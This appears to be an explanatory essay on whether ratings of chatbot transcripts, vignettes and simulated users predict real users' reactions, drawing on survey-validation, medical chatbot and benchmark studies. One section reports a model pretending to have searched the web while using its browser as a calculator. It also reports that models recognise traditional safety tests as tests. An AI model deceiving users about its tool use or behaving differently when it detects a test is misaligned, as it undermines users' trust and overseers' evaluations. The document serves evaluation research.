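# Do judgments of AI made from transcripts predict reactions in live interaction?

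## What is compared, and what it means to predict

Transcript-based judgment is the rating of an AI system's behavior by someone who only reads the written record of a conversation. Much of what developers, researchers and regulators believe about the safety or kindness of chatbots rests on such ratings or on similar methods, in which people watch a recording of a robot, or read a few sentences about an imaginary AI and say how they would react. Users take part in the conversation themselves, often about a matter that is important to them. Whether the outsider's judgment predicts the user's reaction is a question about measurement. Similar questions arise in older fields, such as sociology, with survey answers and conduct, and medicine, with written cases and patients.

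OpenAI's post *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) includes a sample exchange in which a frightened user writes that aircraft hover over the house, steal the user's thoughts and insert new ones. ChatGPT answers that no aircraft can do this, offers a short calming exercise, suggests talking to a professional or a trusted friend, and gives the number of a crisis line. Suppose a psychologist reads the exchange and marks it "safe". The question is how much we can learn from that rating about how the next user will react in a live conversation.

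One expert found no serious fault in the published exchange, but this is limited evidence because another expert might have found one. When psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies for OpenAI, they agreed on whether a reply was desirable in 71 to 77 percent of cases. The exchange also leaves out "many earlier messages", so its readers do not know what led up to it.

The psychologist's judgment could also fail to predict live reactions for two other reasons. First, the psychologist may not react as the user did, who may have felt calmer, or patronized, or may have closed the window halfway through. Second, the next user may never have this conversation. That person might argue, hint at the fear without naming it, or come back every night for a month, and ChatGPT would then write something else. Evidence on one problem does not settle the other, because a reader could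 share a user's feelings exactly and still be reading a chat that almost nobody has.

### Static judgments and live interaction

A vignette is a short description of a situation, usually written, that people read before saying how they judge it or what they would do. In a factorial survey, also called a vignette experiment, researchers systematically vary the features of the description to measure how much each one affects people's answers. For example, Steiner, Atzmüller and Su (2016), in *Designing Valid and Reliable Vignette Experiments for Survey Research*, combined gender, education, experience, industry and parental leave into 162 fictional employees and asked Austrians what income would be fair for them. Some vignettes are video or audio clips, and these overlap with recorded demonstrations, which are films or sound recordings of a system dealing with somebody else. Unlike a vignette,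 a transcript records a conversation that took place, though not always with a real user. In live interaction, the person and the system respond to each other through messages, speech or movements.

Vignettes, transcripts and recordings are static in that the judge cannot change them. *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) draws the distinction differently and treats it as a spectrum. The paper calls an evaluation interactive if it tracks how a conversation develops over many turns or affects the user over time, so a study of long chat logs counts as interactive even though the researchers only read them. The question of prediction, however, requires separating whether the judge takes part in the conversation from how long the record is.

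AI evaluation relies on several kinds of static judgments. The cheapest kind made by humans is the crowd rating. *Online vs Offline* (Svikhnushina and Pu, 2024) describes two ways to collect these ratings. In the "online" arrangement, workers chat with a system and then rate it, which gives a first-party rating. In the "offline" arrangement, other workers rate finished dialogues, which gives a third-party rating.

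When the subject is dangerous, experts rate the transcripts instead of a crowd. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), six mental health clinicians rated 90 conversations about suicide risk. Each conversation was between a chatbot and a simulated user, a language model playing a person based on one of ten profiles that clinicians had written. The study was part of developing *VERA-MH* (2026), a safety test that uses a rubric written with clinicians to turn such conversations into a report card for each chatbot.

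Increasingly, language models also read and score the transcripts. OpenAI uses them to grade ChatGPT's replies on a measure called "not_unsafe", which records only that a reply contains nothing the company's policy forbids. This is a narrower claim than "safe" and much narrower than "helpful". Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also automates the conversation with its tool Petri. One model acts out the scenarios and a second scores the transcripts, so no person needs to be present at any stage. The results have fed into the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

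Unlike other static materials, logs of real use record conversations that actually happened. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), clinicians read 600 randomly sampled sessions between a mental health chatbot and its users. This sampling narrows the second gap, but only for users who had agreed to share their data. It does not narrow the first, because the clinicians did not take part in the conversations.

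### Four differences

The most obvious difference is whether the judge reads the interaction or takes part in it. *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) treats this standpoint as one dimension of its evaluation framework and the criterion as another. The criterion can be quality (was the answer accurate?) or preference (did you enjoy it?), and a study can ask readers or participants about either. A reader may find a story good and still dislike it. If a study asks readers about accuracy and participants about enjoyment, it will find a disagreement that has nothing to do with who took part, so a fair comparison asks both groups the same question.

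Contingency is a property of the conversation itself. What the user writes shapes what the AI writes, which shapes what the user writes next. Lee and colleagues give this an exact form. They describe an interaction as a sequence of pairs (s₁, a₁), (s₂, a₂) and so on, where s is the state of the system, mostly the text on the screen, and a is the action the user takes. Each new state depends on the state and the action before it:

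sₜ₊₁ = Transition(sₜ, aₜ)

A transcript is one such sequence. If the next user takes a different action at the second step, everything from the third state onward may be different, and the rating of the original sequence doesn't cover it. The meaning of a message also depends on what came before it. OpenAI points out that a request that looks ordinary alone can mean something quite different after earlier signs of distress.

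Transcript readers and live users also differ in what they have at stake. Reading a vignette about a lonely man and his chatbot doesn't make someone lonely, and they lose nothing by giving a careless answer. A user in distress may act on what the chatbot writes, or put off seeing a doctor because of it. However, live interaction does not guarantee real stakes. In the dialogues that Svikhnushina and Pu used, participants wrote their own messages but played out an assigned emotion and situation for six turns.

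Finally, duration ranges from one exchange to months. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a short test can miss a harm. The harm may be compositional, meaning that each reply looks benign but the repetition does damage, or emergent, meaning that the behavior appears only after several turns. For example, someone who talks to an AI companion daily may change in mood and judgment over weeks even though each reply would pass a safety test. Transcript readers miss such harms partly because they are given too little material. A reader with three months of logs could notice the repetition, though not necessarily its effect on the person.

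Test designers can remove the four differences one at a time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report on an updated model, includes tests on fixed dialogues, which grade only the last reply, and tests in which a simulated user reacts to each of the model's replies, which grade every reply. The simulated user restores contingency and some length, but no one is in distress or has a first-party view to report. If static ratings turn out to predict poorly, it matters which difference is responsible, because designers can easily simulate a user's reactions, but real stakes require real people, and experiments with suicidal users soon reach ethical limits.

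### Four meanings of "predict"

For a whole population, the most demanding sense of "predict" is to get the average level of a reaction right, such as how supported users feel on a scale or what share of replies go wrong. Safety tests are often not designed to do this. OpenAI estimates in its post that only about 0.01 percent of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so it tests on conversations selected for their difficulty and warns that the resulting error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. A score of 0.90 on such a test therefore does not mean that one in ten distressed users gets a bad reply.

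A static judgment might instead predict the effect of a change. The direction of the effect (whether the new version is better or worse) is easier to predict than its size, but even the direction can be uncertain. In OpenAI's test with simulated users, the score for conversations about self-harm fell from 0.967 for the previous model to 0.901 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant drop. OpenAI's experiments with live traffic, however, showed no increase in undesirable replies. Either the test exaggerated a problem, or the live experiment was not sensitive enough to detect a rare one. The company said it would investigate.

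Third parties might also predict the ranking of several systems, which may be all that a buyer choosing among chatbots needs. Or they might predict how one person reacts to one conversation, which is the hardest task because the reader often lacks the facts on which the reaction depends. For example, *Safe for Whom?* (2025) rates from 1 to 7 how likely a reply is to harm a specific user, and advice to take on major debt gets a 7 if that user has no income. A chat log may not mention the user's income. Anthropic notes that in conversations about suicide, even the user's intention is often ambiguous.

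An example with invented numbers shows how much these senses can differ. Three chatbots each have four conversations with distressed users. After each conversation, the user rates how supportive the chatbot was from 1 to 7, and an outside reader rates the same conversation on that scale. Both columns list the ratings in the same order.

| Chatbot | Readers' ratings | Readers' average | Users' ratings | Users' average |
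|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 6, 6, 5 | 6 | 5, 3, 7, 5 | 5 |
| B | 6, 5, 5, 4 | 5 | 3, 1, 5, 3 | 3 |
| C | 5, 4, 4, 3 | 4 | 2, 1, 3, 2 | 2 |

The readers predict the ranking perfectly, with A best, then B, then C. But their average ratings are too high, by one point for A and by two for B and C. If the developer releases every chatbot that averages at least 4, it would release all three based on the readers' ratings but only A based on the users'. The readers also correctly predict that A scores higher than B, but they put the difference at one point when the users put it at two. Their ratings also miss differences between individual users. They gave two of B's conversations a 5, but one of those users gave a 1 and the other a 5.

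Studies usually summarize such data with a correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely pairs of values follow a straight line, where 0 means no linear relation. In the example, the correlation is 0.98 between the three pairs of averages, 0.53 across all twelve conversations, and exactly 0 within any one chatbot. A reader's rating therefore doesn't help identify the users whom chatbot B failed. Citing the 0.98 as proof that readers "predict user experience" would be misleading, because it shows only that they predict the average experience with each chatbot.

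In *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, the statisticians Bland and Altman (1986) warned physicians against treating correlation as agreement. Two methods correlate perfectly if their results lie on any rising straight line, even if one result is always double the other, but they agree only if their results are equal. In one example, two devices for measuring breath flow correlated at 0.94, but one could read about 80 liters per minute below the other or 76 above it, a difference too large for clinical use. Bland and Altman also noted that a method that gives inconsistent results when repeated cannot agree well with another method. Likewise, when two experts judge the same reply differently, neither can be expected to match the user reliably.

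Neither of the two instruments that Bland and Altman compared gave the true value. With AI, people dispute whether the user's own rating is the true value, and the three positions in the debate divide partly over this. The first holds that vignettes, transcripts and recordings predict live reactions well enough for most purposes, especially for directions and rankings, and allow more control than live studies can. The second holds that the reactions and harms that matter arise in the exchange itself, so only tests with live users can measure them. The third holds that the participant is not the right standard for judging harm, because a user may enjoy or trust a conversation that an outside reader can see is harmful.

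## The case for relying on vignettes, transcripts and recordings

Defenders of static methods point out that no two people have the same live conversation with a chatbot. If one user finds it cold and another finds it kind, the difference may come from the users, what they typed or how the chatbot answered. With transcripts, a researcher can test whether an apology makes a reply seem kinder by writing two versions that differ only in the apology and giving each to a random half of the readers. If the average ratings differ by more than chance would explain, the apology is the cause. A company can also split its live users at random between two versions of a chatbot, but the conversations diverge after the first reply, so the comparison measures the effect of the whole system rather than the apology alone.

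### Control, cost and ethics

Aguinis and Bradley (2014), in *Best Practice Recommendations for Designing and Implementing Experimental Vignette Methodology Studies*, recommend vignettes to management researchers. Experiments identify causes but often take people out of their normal surroundings, while studies of real workplaces rarely establish what caused what. A carefully written scenario keeps some of the realism and still lets researchers decide which facts vary. They cite a study in which participants rated 32 job applicants who differed in five features, each with two possible values. That is enough applicants to cover every combination of features, a set that a real employer is unlikely to receive.

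In medicine, *The use of experimental vignette studies to identify drivers of variations* (Sheringham, Kuhn and Burt, 2021) reviewed 21 vignette experiments on why some patients receive worse care than others. Most often, researchers had used vignettes to test ideas they could not examine directly with real patients. For example, a doctor never meets two patients who differ only in ethnicity, but can easily read descriptions of two who do. Sheringham and colleagues answer the objection that vignettes are not real life by pointing out that records of real care are incomplete too. Physicians' notes omit some of what they did, and audio recordings of consultations omit body language. The reviewers still judged only ten of the 21 studies to be of good quality.

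Static material is also cheaper and easier to produce than interactive formats such as simulated consultations, which only three of the 21 studies used. Experiments on real behavior may also require deception. To measure discrimination in hiring, researchers send fictitious applications to real employers, who spend time on them. Forster and Neugebauer (2024), in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, acknowledge that a survey costs less, can vary more features and doesn't deceive employers, although their results count against using surveys for this purpose.

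The ethical argument for static tests of AI is strongest where a bad reply could hurt someone. The clinicians who rated simulated conversations about suicide risk could find dangerous replies without exposing a suicidal person to them. Static tests also help with rare situations. OpenAI estimates that about one message in 10,000 shows possible signs of psychosis or mania, so an evaluator who samples live traffic would find few. An evaluator who uses written cases can start with a hundred, and another laboratory can repeat the test on the same cases.

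Sheringham and colleagues warn, however, that if every participant sees the same male actor and the same female actor, differences in participants' answers may be due to those two people rather than to their sex. Likewise, ratings of a single transcript may reflect the particular conversation, however many people rate it. Researchers can reduce this problem by making several versions of each case.

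### The Swiss naturalization votes

A vignette study can have these advantages and still fail to predict what people do. Testing this requires a behavioral benchmark, a record of what people did, and Switzerland provided an unusually good one. Until 2003, voters in some municipalities decided by secret ballot whether individual immigrants became citizens, after receiving an official leaflet describing each applicant. Hainmueller and Hangartner (2013), in *Who Gets a Swiss Passport?*, collected the leaflets and results of 2,429 such referendums in 44 municipalities.

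Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, then tested whether a survey could recover the reasons behind those votes. They invented applicants who varied at random in seven attributes: sex, country of origin, age, years in Switzerland, education, language skills and integration. Each respondent completed ten tasks in one of five designs. In the single vignette, respondents read a short paragraph about one applicant and accepted or rejected them. In the paired vignette, they read about two applicants on one screen and decided on each. The single and paired conjoints presented the same facts in a table, like a résumé. The fifth design was a paired conjoint in which respondents had to choose one of the two applicants.

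The researchers drew their main sample of 1,979 Swiss citizens at random from the municipalities that had held these referendums. To approximate the original voters, they analyzed only people aged 30 or over who said they had voted in such referendums. They also ran the forced-choice design with students and staff of a large university in Zurich.

To measure fit, Hainmueller and colleagues compared effects. An effect here is the number of percentage points that an attribute adds to the chance of rejection, compared with a reference value such as Dutch origin. There were 21 effects. If bₖ is one of them as estimated from the votes, and sₖ is the same effect as estimated from a survey design, then the average error of the design is

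(|s₁ − b₁| + |s₂ − b₂| + … + |s₂₁ − b₂₁|) / 21

| Design | Average error (points) | Largest error (points) | Effects significantly off | Correlation with actual votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired conjoint | 2 | 9 | 4 of 21 | 0.44 |
| Paired vignette | 3 | 15 | 4 of 21 | 0.29 |
| Paired conjoint, forced choice | 4 | 21 | 6 of 21 | 0.34 |
| Single vignette | 4 | 17 | 9 of 21 | 0.26 |
| Single conjoint | 5 | 19 | 7 of 21 | 0.29 |
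| Forced choice, university sample | 7 | 28 | 14 of 21 | 0.13 |

An average error of 2 points is less impressive than it sounds, because most attributes other than origin hardly affected the votes. Applicants from Turkey, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina and the former Yugoslavia were about 15 to 19 points more likely to be rejected than similar Dutch applicants. Even so, a survey that found no effects would have missed by only about 3 or 4 points on average, and the two single-profile designs did no better than that. The stronger evidence for the paired conjoint is that it reproduced the large penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants almost exactly. In the single vignette, none of the origin effects differed significantly from zero, so a researcher who had used only that design could have concluded that Swiss voters did not discriminate by origin.

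The correlations in the table show how well each design ranked the real applicants. Hainmueller and colleagues used the survey effects to predict each applicant's chance of rejection, then compared the predictions with the actual share of "no" votes. The paired conjoint reached 0.44. Predictions using effects estimated from the votes themselves reached only 0.58, so much of what decided a vote was not in the attributes, and the survey came fairly close to the best prediction they allowed. It was much less accurate about the overall rejection rate, predicting about 21 percent when the actual rate was 37 percent.

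Hainmueller and colleagues suspect that inattention explains most of the difference between the designs, although they did not set out to test this. In the single vignette, 72 percent of respondents accepted every applicant, compared with 56 percent in the paired conjoint. Respondents who accept everyone show no effect of origin or any other attribute, which pulls all the estimates toward zero. Respondents who judged pairs also spent about 60 percent longer on the task but did not complain more about its length.

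The result in the university sample was the reverse of the main finding. These respondents penalized German and Austrian applicants by 10 and 8 points but did not penalize Turks and Yugoslavs. A developer who asks crowd workers to rate a chatbot's conversations with teenagers or patients takes a similar risk, because the raters may care about different things than the users.

The test was harder than it had to be, because the survey took place more than ten years after the last votes and people may hide discrimination by origin from a researcher. Hainmueller and Hangartner had found earlier that ordinary opinion surveys about immigration differed sharply from the votes, so the paired conjoint's good result is weak evidence for the accuracy of surveys in general.

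### What the voters had in front of them

The real decision was very close to the one a respondent makes in a vignette study after reading a short profile. The leaflets reached voters two to six weeks before the ballot, and most voters relied on them, according to Hainmueller and Hangartner. Some voters knew an applicant personally or had heard gossip, but such private knowledge would have needed an enormous influence to account for the effect of origin.

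Fu and Li (2024), in *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment*, give this match as a main reason for the survey's success. In their model, a person values an option A by adding up its attributes:

V(A) = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₖuₖ

Here u is how much the person likes an attribute and α is the weight it gets, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose a voter considers ten things about a candidate, with equal weight, and corruption is one of them. Its weight is 0.1. If a survey mentions only corruption and one other thing, and respondents consider nothing else, the weight of corruption rises to 0.5 and its effect is five times as large. The weights can also shift depending on which attributes stand out, and Fu and Li show that this can change the attributes' order of importance or even turn a positive effect into a negative one.

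In the Swiss study, respondents and voters considered almost the same facts. Fu and Li contrast this with an experiment by Boas, Hidalgo and Melo, in which voters punished a corrupt politician in a survey but did nothing when they received the same information about their own mayor.

Even the Swiss survey omitted something that affected the real votes. Some leaflets mentioned a period of unemployment, which raised the share of "no" votes by about 6 points, but unemployment was not among the survey's seven attributes, so respondents could not react to it. The single vignette looked most like the leaflet but did poorly, which led Hainmueller and colleagues to warn that "merely matching the appearance of decision tasks is insufficient". It seems to have mattered more that respondents came from the right population and paid attention.

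The result is also specific to decisions made by secret ballot. In 2003, Switzerland's Federal Court ruled against these ballots, partly because rejected applicants had a right to appeal and voters gave no reasons. Hainmueller and Hangartner (2019), in *Does Direct Democracy Hurt Immigrant Minorities?*, studied about 1,400 municipalities and found that naturalization rates rose by about 60 percent once elected councils decided instead of citizens. A survey that perfectly reproduced the voters' judgments would have predicted the councils' decisions poorly.

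### From documents to conversations

Some decisions about AI resemble the Swiss vote. A regulator may read a safety report, or a hospital buyer may compare report cards for mental health chatbots, without ever talking to the systems. Researchers could give such people realistic reports that vary in error rates, price and developer, and ask which system they would approve. This task would match the real decision, so the Swiss study gives good reason to expect the answers to show what sways a regulator or a buyer. The answers would not show how patients react to the chatbot the hospital buys.

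A conversation is harder to copy than a leaflet. The Swiss applicant's description stayed the same whatever the voter thought of it, whereas a user's message changes the chatbot's next reply. The researchers could also take their list of attributes from the leaflet, but no such list exists for a user in distress, who may weigh the chatbot's last answer against something a friend said that morning. A reader of the transcript doesn't know what the friend said, and may give the chatbot's tone great weight only because the questionnaire includes a question about it.

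The user messages in static material can still match those in real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe a method called deployment simulation. They take real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and have an unreleased model write the next reply. A grader model then checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. After the release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the rates of misbehavior in the simulated and real conversations.

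Across three releases, the predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For categories of forbidden content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction of the change right in 12 of 13 cases, while OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before, got it right in 7. Predictions were more accurate when the material was closer to current use. They were off by a factor of 1.75 on average with recent ChatGPT conversations, compared with 2.44 with a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The models also reacted differently to artificial material. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labeled at least 98.9 percent of the ones from traditional tests as tests, but only about 5 percent of the real or simulated ones.

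The method has also made large errors. For GPT-5.4, it predicted a rate 21 times too low for one misbehavior, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Overall, the forecasts for that model were no better than assuming that rates would stay the same as in the previous release, though they did better in most categories where the rate changed substantially. Each simulation also stops after one reply, so it leaves out how users would have answered the new model.

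The same grader scored both the simulated and the real conversations, so the correlation of 0.91 shows that old conversations can predict what a new model will write. It doesn't establish that the grader and the users would agree about a reply, because nobody asked the users what they thought of the replies.

### A claim that can fail

The strongest general claim for static studies is that they predict real behavior when researchers build them to match a specific real situation. Participants must resemble the people who will decide or react, have the same information, take the task seriously, and answer the question those people will face. *When Do Factorial Survey Experiments Predict Real Behavior?*, by Möller and Petzold, reviews 16 studies that compared vignette answers with behavior, and adds that accuracy also depends on what is at stake. When acting had little downside for the person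 or social norms were weak, vignettes often identified the right causes but overstated how often people would act. When norms were strong and the downside was large, as in hiring, vignettes got both the causes and the frequency wrong. In the Swiss votes, the norm against discrimination was strong, but voting "no" had almost no downside for the voter.

This claim could become impossible to refute, because a defender can explain away any failure by finding some detail that did not match, such as the length of the text or the time of day. To make it testable, researchers must specify before the study which features have to match and how large an error in the effects, or in the ranking, would count as failure. If those features match and the study still gets the main effects wrong, the claim is false for that kind of decision. Forster and Neugebauer came close to such a refutation with German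 employers, who judged nearly identical applications in real hiring and in a survey. Robotics researchers have made the same kind of comparison for recordings, between reactions to robots on video and in person.

For chatbots, a fair test would use transcripts sampled from real conversations, including some in which the user had something to lose. The readers would come from the same group as the users, and both would answer the same questions. If the readers still ranked the chatbots differently from the users, defenders of transcript studies could no longer attribute the difference to the choice of raters or to unrealistic material.

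## The case for testing with live users

Lee and colleagues represent a conversation as a sequence in which each new state of the screen depends on what the user did before. The writer of a test case chooses the user's actions in advance, while real users choose their own. The case for testing with live users depends on how much difference this makes.

Suppose someone with a terrible headache asks a chatbot what to do. They usually don't know which facts matter, so they may not mention that the pain began within a second. The chatbot can only respond to what they write, so its advice may be worse than its answer to a doctor's full description of the case. The person may then misread the advice, distrust it or pick the wrong one of three suggested illnesses. Their next message steers the conversation again, perhaps toward stress. Finally, the person decides whether to call an ambulance or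 go to bed. A high score on prepared cases shows that the chatbot handles a complete description well, but the person benefits only if the other steps go well too.

This argument shows that a chatbot can do worse with real users than in a test, but not that the loss is large or differs between chatbots. If every chatbot lost ten points with real users, a developer could subtract ten from each test score and keep the ranking. The strength of the case for live testing therefore depends on measurements of this loss.

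### Ten medical scenarios

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine having an illness at home and decide what to do about it. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and revised each one until they agreed on the best of five responses: self-care, a routine doctor's appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, then listed the conditions that could explain each case, and the researchers combined their lists into an answer key.

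Each participant worked through up to two scenarios. The text addressed the participant as "you" and included irrelevant details about daily life and medical history, so participants had to work out what mattered. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers) or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Those given a chatbot could send it as many messages as they liked. Everyone then chose one of the five responses and named the conditions behind the choice. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one condition on the doctors' list.

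Bean and colleagues collected 600 answers from each group. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the three models and asked them the same two questions.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one afterward | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
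| Model alone chooses the right care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases, while participants who used them did so in fewer than 34.5 percent. The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing where to seek care. About 43 percent of these choices were right overall, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

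The drop from 94.9 to 34.5 percent may exaggerate the loss. A longer list of conditions has more chances to match the doctors' list, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The choice of care doesn't have this problem, because everyone picks exactly one option, and accuracy on it fell much less, from 56.3 percent to under 44.2. The comparison with the control group is stronger evidence against relying on prepared tests. Anyone who had seen only the models' own scores would have expected the chatbots to help people, but participants who used them did no better than the control group.

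Asking participants their opinion would not have exposed the failure either. People who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots for medical questions, although they had done no better on one question and worse on the other. A live test therefore needs to record what people conclude or do, as well as how they rate the conversation.

### Where the conversations broke down

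The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about 69 percent of their conversations with participants. So about 26 percentage points disappeared before the participant had a useful suggestion on the screen, and at least another 34 disappeared afterward. Let c be the share of conversations in which the chatbot mentions a relevant condition, p the share of those participants who then name one, and q the share of the remaining participants who name one anyway. Then

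share of correct answers = c × p + (1 − c) × q

A relevant condition appeared in 69% of the chats, but fewer than 34.5% of people named one in their final answer. Even if everyone who named one had seen one in the chat, at least about half of the people who saw a relevant condition there gave a final answer without one.

Someone who rates transcripts can detect the first loss but could easily miss the second, because the right illness appears in the chatbot's reply and the conversation looks like a success. Reading real conversations, as the clinicians did in *Beyond Simulations*, would not show what the patient took away from them.

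To find out what had gone wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of chatbot and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. One person whose scenario described gallstones never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Several people mostly asked closed questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the chatbot could answer.

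The chatbots also made mistakes. In two conversations, the chatbot's first suggestions were right, but it added wrong ones after the participant gave more detail. In two others, it expanded on one incidental term, such as "Saudi Arabia", and ignored the main symptoms. A chatbot gave one participant an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation.

Two people given the brain-bleed scenario sent GPT-4o very similar messages describing a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency, but only one of the two had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, a classic warning sign of this kind of bleeding. That omission may explain the different advice. Either way, a test built on one of these messages would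 have been misleading about what happened to the person who sent the other.

Users can also correct a model's mistakes. In a scenario about kidney stones, Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms at first, but the participant corrected it and reached the right conclusion. A test that graded only the first reply would have recorded a failure.

The later loss came from how participants chose among the suggestions. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34 percent of these were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions participants finally named, 38.7 percent were on the list, so people were only slightly better than the chatbots at separating good suggestions from bad ones. One person explained their choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another appears to have held back a symptom on purpose, to check whether the chatbot's suggestions would fit it.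 In a transcript, this would look the same as forgetting to mention the symptom.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether a standard medical exam would have predicted these results. They took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, and compared each model's score with how well its users did on the matching scenario. The two were largely uncorrelated. In several cases, a model scored above 80 percent on the exam questions while fewer than 20 percent of its users answered correctly.

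### Benchmark questions as conversations

An exam question about gallstones and a scenario about gallstones are different tasks, which could explain some of the mismatch. Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, removed this difference by giving the AI and the users the same questions. After checking for and dropping questions with errors, they used 396 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a common benchmark for language models, on mathematics at three levels, physics and moral reasoning.

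The researchers turned each question into a conversation by showing it to a participant, who had to answer it with the help of an unnamed chatbot, either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. Participants had to send at least one serious message but could otherwise write what they liked. They earned ten cents for each correct answer. Some went straight to the chatbot, while others first tried the question alone. The published dataset contains 7,336 of these conversations.

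Each model also answered each question 50 times without a user. When the models could reply only with a letter from A to D, as in many published benchmarks, their accuracy differed by an average of 21 percentage points from that of people using the same chatbot. When the models could answer freely, the difference fell to 10 points. More than half of the gap therefore came from the letter-only format rather than the absence of a user.

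The remaining 10-point difference is an average, and the differences on individual questions can be larger. Across questions, the accuracy of the AI alone and the accuracy of users with the AI correlated at only about 0.45. Measurement error can't explain this, because Chang and colleagues calculated that two samples from the same underlying accuracies would correlate at 0.88 to 0.94. When they tried to predict the users' results from both the AI's accuracy and the accuracy of people working alone, the best correlation they reached was 0.63.

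The losses were larger with GPT-4o than with Llama-3.1-8b. With GPT-4o, users did worse than the AI alone on 57 percent of questions and better on 15 percent. With Llama-3.1-8b, they did worse on 39 percent and better on 44 percent. GPT-4o's 25-point lead in the test without users shrank to 9 points among people who went straight to the chatbot, and to 5 among those who first tried the question alone. That test ranked the models correctly, but a company using it to decide whether the better model was worth a much higher price would have greatly overestimated the difference.

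Chang and colleagues used another instance of GPT-4o to classify the conversations. Only 34 percent resembled the benchmark, with the user more or less copying the question, the chatbot answering, and the user submitting that answer. They also examined more than 300 conversations with GPT-4o that failed on questions the model always answered correctly on its own. The chatbot gave the right answer in only 36 percent of them. In the rest, it gave a wrong answer or no clear answer, often because the user had asked a related but different question or left out a number the problem required.

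In Bean and colleagues' study, the larger loss came after the chatbot had made a good suggestion. The difference may come from the tasks. A participant who sees the chatbot arrive at option C only has to click on C, while a patient has to choose among several illnesses.

Live testing can also show that a chatbot helps people. With the chatbot, people corrected 54 percent of the answers they had first gotten wrong on their own, and changed only 10 percent of their right answers to wrong ones.

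### Language models as users

Live studies take time and money, and researchers cannot repeat them for every new version of a model. The main argument against live testing is that simulated users can replace people. A simulated patient can forget a symptom or ask a confused question, so the test no longer depends on messages written in advance. This argument holds only if simulated users make the same kinds of mistakes as people.

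Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o as the patient. They told it that it had no medical knowledge, gave it a scenario and let it consult each of the three chatbots, for 300 conversations in all. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 percent of cases and chose the right care in 57.3 percent, well above the human results. The simulated patients' choices also varied far too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, either all ten chose the right care or all ten chose the wrong care.

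The simulated patients' results barely indicated which scenarios people would find hard. If a scenario that was ten points easier for simulated patients was also ten points easier for people, the slope of the line relating the two would be 1. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing care and about zero or slightly negative for naming a condition. With only ten scenarios per chatbot, these estimates are imprecise, but they still exclude a slope of 1.

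Chang and colleagues had more success by training a simulator on real conversations. They trained GPT-4o on the conversations about 237 of their questions to write a participant's next message, and then to choose the answer the participant would submit. They tested it on the other questions, where it had to produce whole conversations by itself.

| Method of predicting users' accuracy | Correlation, GPT-4o | Correlation, Llama-3.1-8b | Average error, GPT-4o | Average error, Llama-3.1-8b |
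|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone, free answers | 0.49 | 0.61 | 20 points | 20 points |
| Simulated user before training | 0.41 | 0.39 | 19 points | 23 points |
| Simulated user after training | 0.63 | 0.65 | 15 points | 17 points |

Training the simulated user raised the correlation by 0.22 for one chatbot and 0.26 for the other, but the untrained simulator had mostly done worse than testing the AI alone. The trained simulator improved on the AI-only test by 0.14 for GPT-4o and only 0.04 for Llama-3.1-8b. It had also learned from conversations with the same two chatbots, and from the same kinds of participants and task, as those used to evaluate it, so a developer with a new model or different users would not know whether the gain carries over.

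The largest comparison since then uses a newer chatbot and many more simulators. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles customer service for an airline or a shop. A language model normally simulates the customer. Zhou and colleagues gave the same instructions, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, to 451 people and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent in the main experiment was GPT-5.2.

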